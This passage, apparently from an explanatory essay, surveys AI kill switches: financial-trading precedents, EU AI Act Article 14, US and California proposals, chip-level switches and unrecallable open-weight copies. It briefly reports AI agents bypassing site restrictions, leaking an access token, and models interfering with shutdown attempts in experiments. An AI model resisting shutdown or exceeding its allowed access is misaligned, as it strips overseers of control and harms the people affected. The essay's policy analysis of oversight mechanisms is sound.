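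Control Room's most useful feature may be that it stops model output when Control Room itself breaks. FirstEnergy's alarm system failed silently and left everything running. A research laboratory can probably tolerate a few unnecessary halts, but a hospital relying on a model during an operation might not be able to.

OpenAI wants to remove the human delay too. Axios reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would amount to an automatic limit. The failure on 20 September is a reason to test such a limit often, and to have a person confirm each time that the job has really stopped.

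### European rules: trading firms first, AI later

Financial regulators have more experience with compulsory kill switches than AI regulators do. Since January 2018, firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union have had to be able to cancel their outstanding orders immediately. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 also requires them to be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Their compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

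The same regulation requires automatic limits. A firm must cap how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy, and the system must shut off at that cap until a designated person turns it back on. Knight's router made roughly 19,000 trades for each customer order, so even a cap of 1,000 would have stopped most of them. Real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds. The American market access rule that Knight violated also requires automatic checks before orders reach the market.

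These rules are a useful precedent, but breaches of them are easier to detect than an AI agent's misbehaviour. A computer can count orders and compare the total with a limit, but deciding whether an agent has gone beyond its instructions takes judgement. This helps explain why OpenAI allows 30 minutes for an alert, while European traders get five seconds. Simple counts could still help with agents. For example, a company could limit how many files an agent deletes in a minute without having to judge why it is deleting them.

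Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". This requirement addresses the problem the Ethiopian pilots had with their cut-out switches.

The duty is not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. Whether a system is "high-risk" depends mainly on what it is for, so a general coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably fall outside Article 14.

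### Proposals in Washington and California

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes three bills proposed in Congress in the months after the Hugging Face incident. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order in the same period.

| Proposal | Date | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | 23 July 2026 | Make large developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems |
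| Stop Rogue AI Act | 15 September 2026 | Have the federal standards institute, NIST, write standards for controlling AI agents |
| California Executive Order N-9-26 | 18 September 2026 | Have state agencies recommend an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models |
| AI Emergency Button Act | 24 September 2026 | Require AI kill switches |

The AI Kill Switch Act gives the most detail on who could order a stop. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that an order could follow a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

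The damage threshold would be too slow for a fast incident. At its average rate, Knight took about ten minutes to lose $100 million. An official would then have had to hear about the loss, consult two others, issue the order and wait for the company to carry it out. The loss-of-control trigger could apply sooner because it does not require harm to have happened, but it depends on the developer or someone else reporting the problem. OpenAI does not always report problems quickly. TechSpot reports that one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June 2026, and the authorities learned of it only in September.

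Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before the end of 2026. It was still in committee in mid-September, and by November its supporters were looking to the next Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of the three bills that has not become law by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. President Trump has praised the idea of being able to stop AI, but told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports.

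Newsom's order revived an idea from a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). Mills's *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (2026) reports that the agencies also had to advise on placing independent inspectors inside AI laboratories, because critics worried that developers were vouching for their own safety. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named outside advisers five days later. The recommendations, which were due on 16 November, do not oblige companies to build anything, so a compulsory switch would need further state action.

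### Copies that nobody can recall

All these proposals work best when the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Many developers publish their models' weights instead, so anyone can download and run them. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once people have copied it, the developer cannot switch those copies off and may not know where they are. Removing the download would resemble CrowdStrike's withdrawal of its bad file, which protected new machines but did nothing for those that had already received it.

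In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office, Ted Lieu argues for the bill by warning that "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers keep the weights private, are already hacking other companies without permission. A law aimed at developers could reach those models. If a model's weights have been published or stolen, the remaining kill switches belong to cloud companies and data centres, which would first have to find the model among all their customers' work.

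Some researchers therefore want to build kill switches into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Nitzberg suggests that each data-centre chip should need a signal every minute to keep working. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among other controls, including monitoring of large data centres and agreed levels of AI ability that would trigger a halt.

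A chip that needs permission to run would stop an unauthorised copy of an AI system without anyone having to find it. But chips already in use would lack the feature, and smaller models can run on ordinary computers. Castro (2024) objects in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that the feature would make American chips more expensive and leave users in the US and abroad worried that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computing.

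Amazon EC2's leases on its machines also depended on regular checks, and during Amazon's 2025 outage, renewing them all at once overwhelmed the system. A permission signal for AI chips could fail in the same way on a much larger scale, so its designers would need to plan how to restart the chips as carefully as how to stop them.

Switching off AI everywhere would be harder still. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, calls a global stop "an almost impossible thing to do". In a separate assessment of extreme options, he says that shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services and probably not work completely, because the network has so many alternative routes. A high-altitude nuclear explosion could damage electronics with its electromagnetic pulse, but the effect would be highly uncertain and the explosion could lead to nuclear war.

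### Actions already taken, and people who depend on the model

Even a prompt local stop does not undo what an AI has already done. TechSpot mentions an internal OpenAI model that posted a researcher's access token publicly. Halting the model would not have made the token secret again, so someone had to cancel it separately. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is useful because it still works after the agent has finished.

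A broad stop can also do harm. Businesses that use the model to answer customers or write software would face an outage, which McEachran advises companies to plan for. The more organisations depend on a model, the more reluctant its owner will be to turn it off. A sound older model would reduce the disruption if customers could switch to it, as ChatGPT's users did when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. A developer would have no such substitute if it found the same fault in every version it had kept.

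Vermeer doubts that companies would use even a simple switch, because shutting down costs them money and helps their competitors. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against this, since it accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. But it acted after embarrassing incidents had become public or were about to. The pauses also mainly affected models in development, which is a weaker test than cutting off a product that millions of people were using.

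*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should have a switch as well. If one developer notices a serious problem in another company's system, it could take hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. That is plausible, since the New York Stock Exchange phoned Knight five minutes after trading began and the orders continued for another 40 minutes. A shared emergency contact list would be an easy first step. Letting officials order a stop would also settle who decides when a company hesitates, though officials would usually know less than the company about what else the stop would affect.

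### Why local stops are worth building

People who think emergency stops are workable mostly have modest measures in mind. Vermeer has doubts about a global switch, but he told Hall that local action could have been enough for the incidents so far, and that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." The defenders only need to know where the system is running. In OpenAI's September incident, stopping the job by hand worked as soon as someone did it, which supports his view.

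Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks of a kill switch as a set of actions that stop an AI, isolate it or safely reduce what it can do. Those actions depend on companies deciding beforehand when to use them. Without the right policies, he says, "they have no prayer". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, considers the image of a single switch misleading, but agrees with Kahana that better monitoring is essential.

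A kill switch does not have to work against every imaginable AI to be worth having. One would have shortened most of the incidents that have actually happened, provided that somebody had tested it and was ready to use it. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, one of the harshest critiques, dismisses the federal bill as science fiction turned into policy. It imagines an AI that has disabled air traffic control across the United States and changed the passwords on its own servers. Such a system might well defeat an ordinary switch. In some experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is a good reason to keep the switch where the model cannot reach it.

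Testing a kill switch takes little work compared with dealing with one that fails. A laboratory could start a harmless job every week, trigger the automatic stop and time how long the output takes to end. This drill might have revealed the broken shutdown at OpenAI before 20 September.
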